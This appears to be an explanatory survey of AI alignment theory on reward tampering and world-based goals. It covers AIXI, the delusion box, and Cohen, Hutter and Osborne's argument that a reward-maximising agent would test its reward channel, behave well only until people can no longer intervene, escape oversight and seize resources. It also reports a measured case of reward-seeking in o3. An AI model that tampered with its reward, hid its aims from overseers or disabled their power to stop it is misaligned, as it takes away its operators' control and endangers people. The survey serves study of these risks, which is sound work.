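# Can a reward-maximising agent be aligned by specifying a goal about the actual world?

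## What the question asks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system, called an agent, learns from reward, a number that its designers intend as a measure of how well it is doing. The agent repeatedly takes an action, then receives an observation through its sensors or input channel, followed by a reward. More capable agents also plan. They use a world model, an internal account of how the world is and how it responds to actions, to predict the results of each course of action before choosing one.

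AI alignment is the work of getting such systems to pursue what their designers intend. Reward makes this harder because an agent that aims only for a high reward can get it by taking control of whatever produces the reward, which works as well as doing the intended job and sometimes better. Researchers call this reward tampering. Older texts call it wireheading, a name that Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, traces to rats that went without food to keep stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains through a wire. One proposed remedy is to give the agent a goal about the state of the world instead of one about its reward or sensory input. The question is how much easier that would make alignment.

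### An apricot on a plate

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, gives the example of someone who wants an agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent's observation is the picture from a video camera pointed at the room. A person watches the same picture and presses a button whenever an apricot appears on the plate. Each press gives the agent a reward of 1, and otherwise the reward is 0.

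The agent's target could be the button press (strictly, the arrival of the 1), a camera image that shows an apricot, or an apricot on the plate. These usually occur together, but they are easy to separate.

| What happens | Reward arrives | Image shows an apricot | Apricot on the plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent puts a real apricot on the plate | yes | yes | yes |
| The agent puts a convincing wax apricot there | yes | yes | no |
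| The agent presses the button itself | yes | no | no |
| The agent puts a real apricot there while the person is out of the room | no | yes | yes |
| The agent puts a real apricot there while the camera is broken | no | no | yes |

Arbital lists four ways for an agent to get the reward without the apricot: fool the person with cheap fakes, take over the physical button, change how a press of the button translates into what the agent receives, or take over the incoming reward channel. The wax apricot is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what the designer intended. Pressing the button is also reward hacking, but it counts as tampering too because the agent has taken control of the process that produces the reward. It is not always clear whether a hack involves tampering (a television screen in front of the lens could be classified either way).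 Arbital concludes that a reward button cannot scale as an alignment method, because a sufficiently advanced agent will have these other options.

A goal is observation-based if its fulfilment depends only on what reaches the agent. Examples are receiving a 1 and seeing an image that looks like an apricot. A goal is world-based if its fulfilment depends on the state of the world, whether or not the agent observes it. If the goal is to have an apricot on the plate, an apricot there counts as success even when the camera is broken. The apricot is a latent variable, meaning that the agent infers it from observations and never observes it directly. A world-based goal can still be the wrong one. If the goal is for the physical button to be down, the agent could satisfy it with a piece of tape.

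Arbital also formalises the example, using variables $E_{1,t}, \ldots, E_{n,t}$ to describe the environment at time $t$, where $E_{1,t} = 1$ means that there is an apricot on the plate. The agent receives the camera picture $S_t$ and the reward $R_t$, and outputs an action $A_t$. During training, a clamp restricts actions to a narrow range, such as numbers between 0 and 0.5. Within that range, the agent can affect only $E_1$ to $E_m$, and $E_{m+1}$ to $E_n$ stay at zero. As long as they do, $R_t = E_{1,t}$, so the reward exactly matches whether there is an apricot on the plate.

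Once the clamp comes off, the agent can also move the remaining variables, and some of their settings yield reward with no apricot and for less effort. Nothing in the training record distinguishes an agent that pursues $E_1$ from one that pursues $R$. According to Arbital, current training methods would probably produce an agent that makes apricots in the first phase and takes the easier route in the second. The designer wants an agent that uses its wider range of action to get $E_1$ more effectively. An agent that stopped learning when the clamp came off would avoid tampering, but it would be of little use.

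### AIXI, an agent that maximises reward by definition

The cleanest case of a reward-maximiser is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computable environment, which is to say every world that some computer program could simulate. It gives simpler worlds more weight, discards those that its experience has ruled out, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule in one line, which in slightly shortened notation becomes:

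$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left[ r_k + r_{k+1} + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_{1:m}) \,=\, e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a$ is an action, $r$ is a reward, and $e$ is a percept, meaning an observation together with the reward that arrives with it. The subscript $k$ marks the present cycle and $m$ the last cycle of the agent's life. The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might describe how the environment works. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and $U(q, a_{1:m})$ is the sequence of percepts that $q$ produces in response to the actions of cycles 1 to $m$. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs whose output matches $e_{1:m}$, the full sequence of percepts under consideration, including everything the agent has already perceived. $\ell(q)$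 is the length of the program in bits, so its weight, $2^{-\ell(q)}$, halves with every extra bit.

The term in square brackets is the total reward from now until the end. The sums to its left average over what the agent might perceive, and each $\max$ picks the best action at that point. Sums and maxima alternate because a later choice can depend on what the agent has seen by then. The $\arg\max$ returns the best action itself rather than its value.

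A calculation with made-up numbers illustrates the rule. Suppose that one cycle remains, that placing an apricot succeeds half the time, and that two accounts of the apricot room fit everything so far. In one account, reward comes whenever the button goes down, and in the other, whenever an apricot is on the plate. If the apricot account takes two more bits to write, it gets a quarter of the weight of the button account, so the agent's probabilities are 0.8 for the button account and 0.2 for the apricot account. Placing an apricot has an expected reward of 0.5 on either account. Pressing the button has an expected reward of 0.8, so AIXI presses the button. If more cycles remained, the reward that followed would also rule out the apricot account, which predicted a reward of 0.

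The bracket in AIXI's formula contains only rewards, written $r$. Observations enter the formula as evidence about which program is running, and apricots enter only as something a program might have to simulate to predict the rewards correctly. *General alignment properties* contrasts AIXI in this respect with people, who generally care about things such as dogs, although owners also infer their dogs from sights and sounds.

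The reward in the bracket can be replaced by a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each possible outcome and that the agent uses to rank its plans. Hibbard writes it as $u(h)$, where $h$ is the history of the agent's actions and observations. A reward-maximiser is the special case in which $u(h)$ equals the latest reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions, partly because alignment may require one that users can specify. But a utility function defined on histories need not describe a goal about the world, since it can depend on observations alone. For example, $u(h)$ could return 1 whenever the camera shows an apricot. For the goal to concern the apricot itself, the utility has to depend on the agent's estimate of what is on the plate, as Hibbard proposed.

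No computer can run AIXI exactly. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat it as the upper limit of machine intelligence, which real systems can only approximate. They also say that a significant gap remains between the theory and how developers build AI today, and part of that gap concerns the word "maximise".

### Two senses of "reward-maximising"

AIXI maximises reward because its designer wrote reward into its decision rule. To make a language model, such as those behind today's chatbots and software agents, developers first train a large neural network to predict the next fragment of text, which Wyeth and Hutter describe as still the primary method for frontier systems. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores the attempts, and a training algorithm uses the scores as reward,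 adjusting the network's internal weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Unlike AIXI's designer, the developers do not write a rule for calculating expected reward into the model, and after training it can run without receiving any reward.

"Reward-maximising" can describe an agent whose decision rule is to maximise reward, or a system that reward has shaped in training. A system shaped by reward need not follow that decision rule. For example, a network trained in the apricot room, where the person pressed the button for each apricot, might end up disposed to put apricots on plates, to produce apricot-like images, to please the person, or to get the button pressed. All four dispositions would have earned the same reward as long as the clamp was on.

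It is still unclear which of them training produces. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, mentions the natural assumption that the trained agent adopts its reward function as its own utility function. It says that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Genewein and colleagues likewise leave open how far models trained with reinforcement learning internally make decisions as AIXI does.

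Some evidence suggests that trained models can drift towards the first sense. Researchers at OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research use the term reward-seeking for a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader was rewarding even ones, and the model answered 4. The tendency to side with the grader grew across one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The definition deliberately leaves open whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, so even a strong reward-seeker may not be a small-scale version of AIXI. The researchers expect the tendency to grow because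 every frontier laboratory is scaling up reinforcement learning.

How a designer specifies a goal about the actual world also depends on which of the two senses is meant. With an agent like AIXI, the designer edits the formula. A trained network has no such formula to edit, so the designer has to find a course of training that leaves it with that goal.

### Four questions in one

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, expected goals about a learned model of the world to work for agents designed to act in the physical world. In *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that designers could build a fixed goal of this kind into an agent for most of the things people want. Alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the main conceptual obstacle to alignment is the difficulty of saying what such a goal refers to, which he calls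 *The Pointers Problem*.

These positions are partly about different things. The claim that a world-based goal makes alignment much easier involves at least four separate questions, and answering yes to one doesn't answer any of the others.

- Does the goal remove the motive to tamper? An agent that ranks its plans by whether an apricot is on the plate seems to gain nothing by pressing the button. But it still has to judge from its own evidence whether the apricot is there, and the answer depends on how that judgement enters the calculation.

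- Can the designer state the goal? "Apricot" and "plate" are human words. An agent that learned its world model for itself may carve up the room differently, and may revise its categories as it learns more. Finding what in the model corresponds to the things a goal mentions is the problem of ontology identification.

- Is the chosen quantity safe to maximise? Suppose that the agent does pursue real apricots on the real plate. The person perhaps wanted a snack, and the apricot on the plate was a proxy, a quantity that one can specify and that stands in for what one really wants. An agent that maximises the chance of the apricot staying there has a reason to keep the person from eating it.

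- Can one instil the goal, and check that the system learned it? A trained system may competently pursue, in new situations, a goal other than the one it was rewarded for, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence against this. Arbital points out that if some part of the camera picture always matches the apricot perfectly, an agent that has learned to control that part of the picture will look exactly like one that has learned to want apricots, until it finds a way to produce the picture without the fruit.

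## Formal results on agents that maximise reward

Whether a different goal would remove the motive to tamper depends partly on how strong that motive is in an agent that maximises reward. Two theoretical papers address this using agents modelled on AIXI. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out what such an agent does once it has learned that it can rewrite its own observations. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, considered an agent that does not yet know where its reward comes from, and argued that it would find out and then seek power.

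### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the world into an inner environment, which contains whatever the designer cares about, and a delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. The agent programs the box, which applies the program to each observation from the inner environment and passes on the result. Each action therefore has two parts, a program $d_t$ for the box and an act in the inner environment. If the inner environment produces the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$. The box initially passes observations on unchanged. In the apricot room, a delusion box would be a programmable screen in front of the camera, together with a switch on the line that carries the reward.

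The agent does not know at first that it has a box. Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to give the box's existence a probability, $P(DB)$, as high as their argument needs. They then compare four agents that plan like AIXI but differ in their utility functions and how they weight the future.

| Agent | Source of utility | Uses the box? | What it has the box show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the latest reward | yes | a constant reward of 1 |
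| Goal-seeking | observations that meet a goal, once only | yes | the shortest series of observations that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | each correct prediction of its next observation | yes | anything easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | ruling out possible environments | not consistently | |

For the reward-seeking agent, the reasoning takes a few lines. If the box exists, the agent can program it to deliver a reward of 1 at every step, so using the box is worth at least $P(DB)$ per step. Suppose that honest work earns $\bar r$ on average in a world with a box and, to be generous, 1 at every step in a world without one. Honest work is then worth at most $P(DB)\,\bar r + 1 - P(DB)$. Using the box is better once

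$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

An agent that earns an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will switch to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If the average is 0.9, it will switch by the time it is about 91% sure. The agent may switch sooner in either case, because the calculation overstates the reward from honest work.

The goal-seeking agent uses the box at a much lower $P(DB)$. It can reach its goal only once, and the value of reaching it halves with every step of delay. Suppose putting a real apricot on the plate takes 11 steps, while the box can show a picture of one in a single step. By Ring and Orseau's formula, the agent uses the box once $P(DB)$ passes $2^{1-11}$, or about 0.1%. But Ring and Orseau define a goal as a function of the observations alone, so the picture is enough to satisfy it. The result does not show what an agent would do if its utility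 depended on the real apricot.

The prediction-seeking agent uses the box as soon as it thinks that a box is more likely than not, because it can mispredict real observations but not its own program's output. The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, gains utility by eliminating candidate environments. Watching its own program run gives it no information about the inner environment, so it keeps observing that environment directly. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that this holds only if the box cannot produce random observations itself, since those would surprise the agent endlessly. Hibbard also points out that the knowledge-seeker is very specialised, whereas designers want a way to avoid self-delusion that works for many kinds of agent.

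These results are not a set of theorems. Ring and Orseau support each of their seven numbered statements with what they call "arguments", giving proofs only where possible. Hibbard describes the arguments for the first three agents as incomplete proofs written formally. The argument for the reward-seeker comes closest to a proof, because the inequality follows from the assumptions. The statement about the knowledge-seeker covers only an ideal version that already knows the true environment. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly, but they do not show it.

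Ring and Orseau give a reason to doubt that an agent with a constant reward of 1 would be passive and harmless. In the second half of their paper, the environment can also read and rewrite the agent's code. The only remaining threat to the reward of a reward-seeker with a delusion box is then a change to its code. They argue that, in a simple special case, the best policy for this agent is identical to that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. The reward-seeker can also still see threats coming, because its program for the box can replace the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to block their own view of the environment to collect their utility, and Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

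### Two hypotheses that fit the same rewards

Ring and Orseau supply the delusion box and assume that the agent believes it exists. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne explain how an agent could arrive at such a belief from ordinary experience. Cohen illustrates their argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box, unrelated to the delusion box, displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Since nobody can write a program that models the real world, the agent has to learn how its actions affect the reward.

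As long as nothing has come between the display and the camera, two hypotheses would explain everything the agent has seen. The reward equals either the number on the display or the number the camera picks up. Cohen calls the first the distal model, in which reward depends on the state of the world, and the second the proximal model, in which reward depends on the signal.

The magic box is meant to show that more careful specification would not help. Its number perfectly measures what people want, but the ambiguity remains because any reward has to reach the agent through some physical channel. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) similarly distinguishes badly designed rewards, which call for better design, from tampering, which calls for systems that cannot gain control of their own reward signal.

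One of the podcast's hosts asked whether the designers could hold a false number in front of the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that those rewards did not count. Cohen replied that they would have to tell it through another signal, such as a button. The second hypothesis would then become "reward is what the camera sees, unless the button is down", which is slightly longer but fits the training data just as well. But Cohen thought it worth investigating whether enough demonstrations like this could make this hypothesis too complicated for the agent to give it much weight.

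The argument depends on six assumptions, each of which Cohen defends in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, weighing what it costs to learn something against what the knowledge is worth.
3. It has no large built-in bias in favour of the hypothesis that reward tracks the world.
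4. It can find a cheap experiment that would separate the two hypotheses.
5. If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win.

The first four lead to the experiment. The last two lead from there to the agent taking control, with people as the weaker player.

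### Why the agent tests its reward

In the earlier calculation about the apricot room, one cycle remained and the agent chose the option with the higher expected reward. With many steps remaining, the agent can also give up a little reward to gain information. Suppose that 100 steps remain and that the agent thinks reward is equally likely to track the signal or the world. Honest work earns 0.95 a step in either case. Tampering earns 1 a step if reward tracks the signal and 0 if it tracks the world.

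| Plan | Total if reward tracks the signal | Total if reward tracks the world | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly throughout | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Tamper throughout | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Tamper once, then do whatever pays | 1 + 99 = 100 | 0 + 99 × 0.95 = 94.05 | about 97 |

The agent loses 0.95 reward if the test fails and gains 5 if it succeeds, so the test is worthwhile if the agent assigns the signal hypothesis a probability above about 16%. If a million steps remained, a probability of 0.002% would be enough.

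In the real setup, the test will always refute the hypothesis that reward tracks the world, because the reward reaches the agent through the signal and so tampering with the signal earns a reward of 1. The rival conclusion is that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne write that "no observation can refute that". Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) make the same point about AIXI in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. In one of the computable worlds that AIXI considers, reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. That hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs.

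### From tampering to power

So far the agent has only interfered with a camera, but it goes further because people would object to this. Suppose the operators might notice the single act of tampering and switch the agent off for good, so that it received no more reward. If the chance of this were above about 2%, honest work would again be the best plan in the example. Oversight can therefore deter a reward-maximiser, at least while the operators can act on what they see.

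But by the same calculation, the agent would gain from escaping oversight. A test with no risk of being switched off is worth about 2 units of reward more than honest work, so the agent would give up as much as 2 units to remove the operators' power to stop it. With a million steps remaining, it would give up nearly 25,000. Cohen therefore expects a capable agent to avoid doing anything that looks bad until people can no longer intervene. If so, a long record of good behaviour could come from such an agent as easily as from a harmless one.

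Once the agent controls its reward, the total depends on how long it keeps that control. Cohen's example is an agent that can cut its risk of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million. A person would eventually decide that more effort wasn't worthwhile, but a reward-maximiser's decision rule doesn't penalise the use of energy or materials. The agent might build a defence against comets, which would use energy that people need for things such as growing food. People would resist, and under the sixth assumption they would lose that contest.

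The podcast's hosts suggested that the agent might find it easier to edit the memory cell that holds its reward and leave the world alone. Cohen answered that setting the cell to its maximum would not help an agent that someone might unplug the next day, so the agent would have to guard the computer too. Ring and Orseau made a similar point about the survival of their reward-seeker.

The argument depends heavily on the last two assumptions, which have the least formal support. No one has proved that an agent could seize control of the world's infrastructure. The fifth assumption puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that it could not, and Cohen makes no such claim about agents that are merely as capable as people. In the essay, Cohen allows at most a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent built by careless developers would happen to break at least one assumption, and concludes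 that the probability of an existential catastrophe is at least 39% if human-level AI arrives by 2070. These are personal estimates that Cohen gave to persuade the judges of a prize competition.

### Where the assumptions give way

Cohen says that several known designs each violate one of the assumptions. A chess program violates the third, because to a system that has only ever seen chess positions, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than "I am on a planet where a computer simulates chess games and records the result in a memory cell". Cohen doubts that this will protect agents that work in the physical world. They already need detailed knowledge of computers and cameras, so the signal hypothesis adds little complexity.

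The worked example shows roughly how large the bias would need to be. Under AIXI's weighting by program length, an agent with 100 steps remaining declines the test if the signal hypothesis takes three more bits to write than its rival. With a million steps remaining, the difference must be 16 bits, and each doubling of the remaining time adds only one bit. These are small differences in length for programs that describe a world, so the third assumption is more fragile than it first appears. But the difference could favour either hypothesis, and no one knows how to arrange it on purpose.

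Short horizons undermine the fourth assumption, because a test takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. At even odds, the agent in the example stops testing when fewer than 19 steps remain. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter combine a short horizon with physical isolation. Their agent shares a sealed room with a human operator and cares only about the reward it receives before the door opens. By the time it could affect anything outside, its rewards for that episode are fixed. Given one assumption, which they examine empirically, they prove that the agent eventually learns it gains nothing by influencing the outside world. Such an agent can help the world only through what the operator learns from it. Like AIXI, it would need far too much computation to run.

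A pessimistic agent violates the second assumption. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers a range of plausible world models and judges each plan by the model in which that plan does worst. In the example, the worst case is 95 for honest work and 94.05 for a single test, so the pessimistic agent never runs the test.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, prove more about a simpler pessimistic agent. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that rewards as low as $-L$ are possible, where $L$ is some large number. After a long run of good rewards, it has much more to lose than to gain from change. Suppose it considers causing an event $E$ that has never happened before. One of the programs in its mixture behaves exactly like the familiar world until $E$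 occurs, then gives a reward of $-L$ forever. All the past data fit that program, just as they fit the signal hypothesis. If $E$ has a short description, the program is short too and so has significant weight. Whenever the best value the agent can expect falls to $-1$ or below, a trusted mentor (a person or another program) chooses the action instead.

Ebtekar and Cohen's safety result concerns any event that a program can recognise. If $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest such program and $C$ is a constant, then as long as

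$$L \geq 2^{K(E) + C}$$

the agent's own optimisation never triggers $E$ before a mentor has done so. They also prove that the agent comes to match or outdo its best mentor almost all of the time, while handing over control less and less often. Caution has a price, though. Each extra bit in the description of a catastrophe doubles the $L$ required, and their limit on how often the agent defers for safety grows in proportion to $L$.

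Ebtekar and Cohen list further problems. No computer can run the agent exactly. It avoids good novelties along with bad ones, including any achievement that is beyond its mentors. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop. Still, the agent maximises reward at nearly every step and, given safe mentors, avoids simple kinds of catastrophe. Changing how an agent handles uncertainty is therefore a possible response to Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument, as is replacing reward with a goal about the world.

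### Reward as a message

How far these results apply to real systems depends on whether such systems come to resemble AIXI. AIXI Labs, a small London non-profit whose core team consists of Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and Aram Ebtekar, is working on the premise that they will. In its July 2026 announcement, the lab said that reinforcement learners that keep learning and plan far ahead converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, but that this claim needs to be made more rigorous. It hopes to prove that variants of AIXI are safe and then apply the methods to agents based on language models.

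A commenter on the announcement found it plausible that one can define a series of agents that converges to something like AIXI, but saw little reason to believe that the systems developers actually build will do so.

The commenter's reason was that people use reward to communicate how they want a system to behave. AIXI solves a problem in which reward is only a quantity to accumulate and doesn't have to communicate anything. The commenter was therefore not surprised that no scheme for giving out rewards conveys the designer's wishes to such an agent. Developers have settled on pretraining followed by short episodes of reinforcement learning with a fairly secure reward channel. The commenter thinks they did so partly because these methods communicate what developers want reasonably well, and that they won't give them up for methods that don't.

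This does not undermine the 2022 argument about agents that have reward in their decision rule, but it weakens the inference from those agents to future products. That inference was already in doubt because people also dispute whether training with reward produces a system that seeks reward at all. Cohen offers a partial answer with the example of an agent that meets one unfamiliar video game after another and has to use the score to learn what counts as success. Any agent that learns its goal as it goes along will also depend on some observation. Since observations arrive through physical equipment, the agent could interfere with them, even if we call them messages.

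Cohen, Hutter and Osborne also considered an agent much closer to the one the commenter wants. In an assistance game, a person knows the goal and the agent has to work it out, for example by watching what the person does. Cohen argues that the same ambiguity returns. The agent could suppose that the person acted to bring about good results, or that the person acted to get human-like actions entered into the machine that records them for the agent. Both hypotheses fit every action the agent has seen, because it sees only recorded actions. An agent that adopted the second hypothesis would take over the recording equipment and keep feeding it human-like actions. Cohen concedes that an agent might find the second hypothesis less plausible from the outset than the corresponding one about reward.

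The commenter was not persuaded by this part of the paper. It pairs a learner of unlimited ability with about the crudest communication possible, which the commenter found strange. The commenter also objected that people learn what others want, even though they understand that everything they see and hear comes through their own senses. Finally, the paper ranks the agent's hypotheses by a rough analogy with AIXI, which does not solve the assistance game.

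The point about people seems the strongest. Someone whose friend asks for an apricot does not seriously consider that the friend only wanted to produce a sound. What the person has observed doesn't rule this out, so people must bring a strong expectation to the conversation, and an agent with a similar expectation would break Cohen's third assumption. Cohen's essay attributes much of human motivation to innate drives. If people's understanding of one another also depends on something innate, designers would have to build in or train an equivalent, and the human example doesn't show how. The commenter said it would be interesting to see a series of agents, beginning with ones trained much as they are today, in which each plays the assistance game better than the last until the final one ignores people's messages as AIXI does.

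## Formal results on agents whose goal is a state of the world

A reward-maximiser gains by tampering because the number it maximises comes from equipment it can reach. Researchers have proposed two changes to remove this incentive. The first puts the scoring function inside the agent, so that the agent scores its own plans. This removes one kind of tampering. The second makes that function depend on the state of the world as well as on what the agent sees, and only this change gives the agent a goal about the world.

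### Scoring plans with a fixed function

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) describes agents that have a utility function over their own history of actions and observations. Such an agent predicts the histories that might follow each action, scores them with its current utility function, and takes the action with the highest expected score. A reward-maximiser also predicts what will happen, but it looks for futures in which the reward equipment outputs high numbers.

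The difference matters when the agent can rewrite its own function. Suppose the function returns 1 for every step at which the camera shows an apricot, and the agent considers changing it to always return 1. After the change, the agent would have no reason to do anything, and the camera would show an empty plate. The present function scores that future at 0, so the agent does not make the change.

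Hibbard proved more generally that an agent will never change its program if it discounts the future at a constant rate, nothing in the environment can read or write its program, and it changes its program only for a strict gain. A strictly better program would have to make a better choice than the old one at some point, as judged by the old utility function. But the old program already makes the best choice at every point by that standard. The proof works for any utility function, including one that depends only on observations.

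An agent with an observation-based utility function can still fool its sensors, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent does with the delusion box. Dewey also pointed out that every possible agent fits this form. For any agent, one can write a utility function that returns 1 if each action is the one that agent would have taken and 0 otherwise, so the form alone guarantees very little about behaviour.

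In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, the AI researcher Abram Demski distinguishes an easy and a hard problem of wireheading. The easy problem is that the agent has an incentive to hack the system that gives out rewards, and scoring plans with the current function solves it. The hard problem arises when the function has to represent something the agent must find out, such as how much a person would like a plan. The designer has to define "how much the person likes it" somehow, and the agent can usually manipulate the result.

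Dewey's proposal for agents that learn their goal faces the hard problem. These agents hold a probability distribution over utility functions and value an action $a$ at

$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_u P(u \mid h)\, u(h)$$

The agent weights each history $h$ by its probability and scores it with the functions that would look right if that history came about. *Value learners and wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that can bring a sandwich to someone's workplace or home. If home is nearer, the drone might gain by arranging to receive evidence that the person wants the sandwich there. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when some value-learning agents have a motive to steer what they learn, and designed an "indifferent" agent without that motive.

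### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard's remedy for false sensor readings starts from how people judge things they cannot see. Hibbard's dogs were out of sight during the writing, but Hibbard believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. That judgement came from a mental model shaped by earlier observations. People watching a film receive false observations, but they use these to update their model of a make-believe world without changing their model of the real one.

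The agent works in three steps. First, it looks for the program $q$ that best explains its history, balancing fit against length:

$$q = \arg\max_{q'} P(h \mid q')\, 2^{-\ell(q')}$$

Second, it computes utility from the states of that model. If $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states, then

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Here $u_q$ scores the modelled states, and the sum averages over the agent's uncertainty about them. If the agent is 90% sure that an apricot is on the plate, and an apricot there is worth 1, then $u(h)$ is 0.9. Third, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility over time.

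The history $h$ has to include the agent's actions. An agent that has taped a photograph of an apricot over the lens can then attribute the apricot it sees to the photograph, so its estimate of what is on the plate does not rise.

Hibbard worked through two small examples, each with a delusion box that can replace what the agent sees. In one, a bit keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the bit. By watching the bit, it can predict it with certainty on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages $(3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. With the box permanently on, it would have to guess every time and would average 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

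In the other example, the agent's goal is about something it never sees. Three bits run through a repeating cycle of seven patterns, with a 1% chance of disruption at each step. The agent sees two of the bits and scores 1 for matching the third. The hidden bit always equals the previous value of one of the visible bits, so the agent can work it out by watching them. If the agent switched on the box, it would miss disruptions and its estimates would get worse.

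Hibbard draws the general lesson that these agents avoid self-delusion because they need accurate estimates to get high utility. That explanation fits the two examples better than it fits an agent whose goal is an apricot. The agent cannot change the bits in either example, so all of its utility comes from guessing them correctly. The apricot agent gets utility from the apricot being there, and accurate vision is useful only for getting it there. It avoids taping up a photograph mainly because the photograph does not raise the chance of an apricot in its model. Hibbard also notes that an agent with an accurate model of a fully deterministic world would have no further need to observe it.

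Hibbard states several limits. The argument rests on two examples and does not prove that a broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. The designer has to specify the goal before the agent learns its model, and the specification must then be matched to something in that model. In the second example, the specification was "the environment variable that is not observed", which happened to fit exactly one variable, but another specification might fit none or several. Hibbard therefore does not expect the method to work in arbitrary environments, but thinks designers know enough about the physical world to specify, for example, a particular person's health with text, pictures and recordings.

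Building such an agent also raises practical problems. No known algorithm finds the best model, so the agent must approximate it. The agent also needs a training period with a different utility function that rewards learning the model. Hibbard adds that no one can guarantee how a physical machine will behave, since it may make mistakes or other agents may corrupt it.

### Changing the utility function in AIXI

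Alex Mennen's *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) attaches utility to the world itself within Hutter's framework. Mennen moved the bracket of rewards in AIXI's formula inside the sum over programs and replaced it with a utility $u(q, a_{1:m})$:

$$\sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_{1:m}) \,=\, e_{1:m}} u(q, a_{1:m})\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

A program and a sequence of actions together determine everything that happens in that world, so $u$ can count apricots that no camera shows. Mennen concluded that such an agent is in no danger of wireheading. But someone would have to write a function that takes any program, computes everything that happens in it, and scores how desirable the result is.

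Wyeth and Hutter developed a more rigorous generalisation, but their utility function applies to histories of actions and percepts rather than to states of the world. They prove that a best policy exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make very little difference. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once and gets $1 - 1/t$ for pressing it at step $t$. Waiting one more step is always better, but never pressing yields nothing.

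Some of AIXI's programs stop producing output, so the designer must also decide how to value a history that breaks off. One reading is that the agent has died, in which case the designer must assign utilities to finite histories. Another is that the agent doesn't know what comes next and values the history by its worst possible continuation. The two readings give the same values if rewards are discounted in the usual way, are never negative and can be 0.

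A utility function over histories cannot distinguish an apricot from a perfect picture of one, because two worlds that produce the same history get the same utility. Hibbard's $u(h)$ is technically a function of histories too, so a designer cannot tell from the type of input alone whether a goal is about the world. That depends on whether the function interprets the history through a model that can represent a faked picture as a fake.

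### Which paths lead to reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) put many of these ideas into one framework and state what each assumes. They draw decision problems as causal influence diagrams, in which squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent what it maximises and circles represent everything else. Arrows show what can influence what.

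An agent has an instrumental goal to cause something if it can do so and doing so would increase its reward. No matter how capable the agent is, it can have such a goal only if the causal diagram contains a path of arrows from one of its decisions, through the thing in question, to the reward. Even when there is such a path, the agent may not have the goal, because the influence along the path may be zero.

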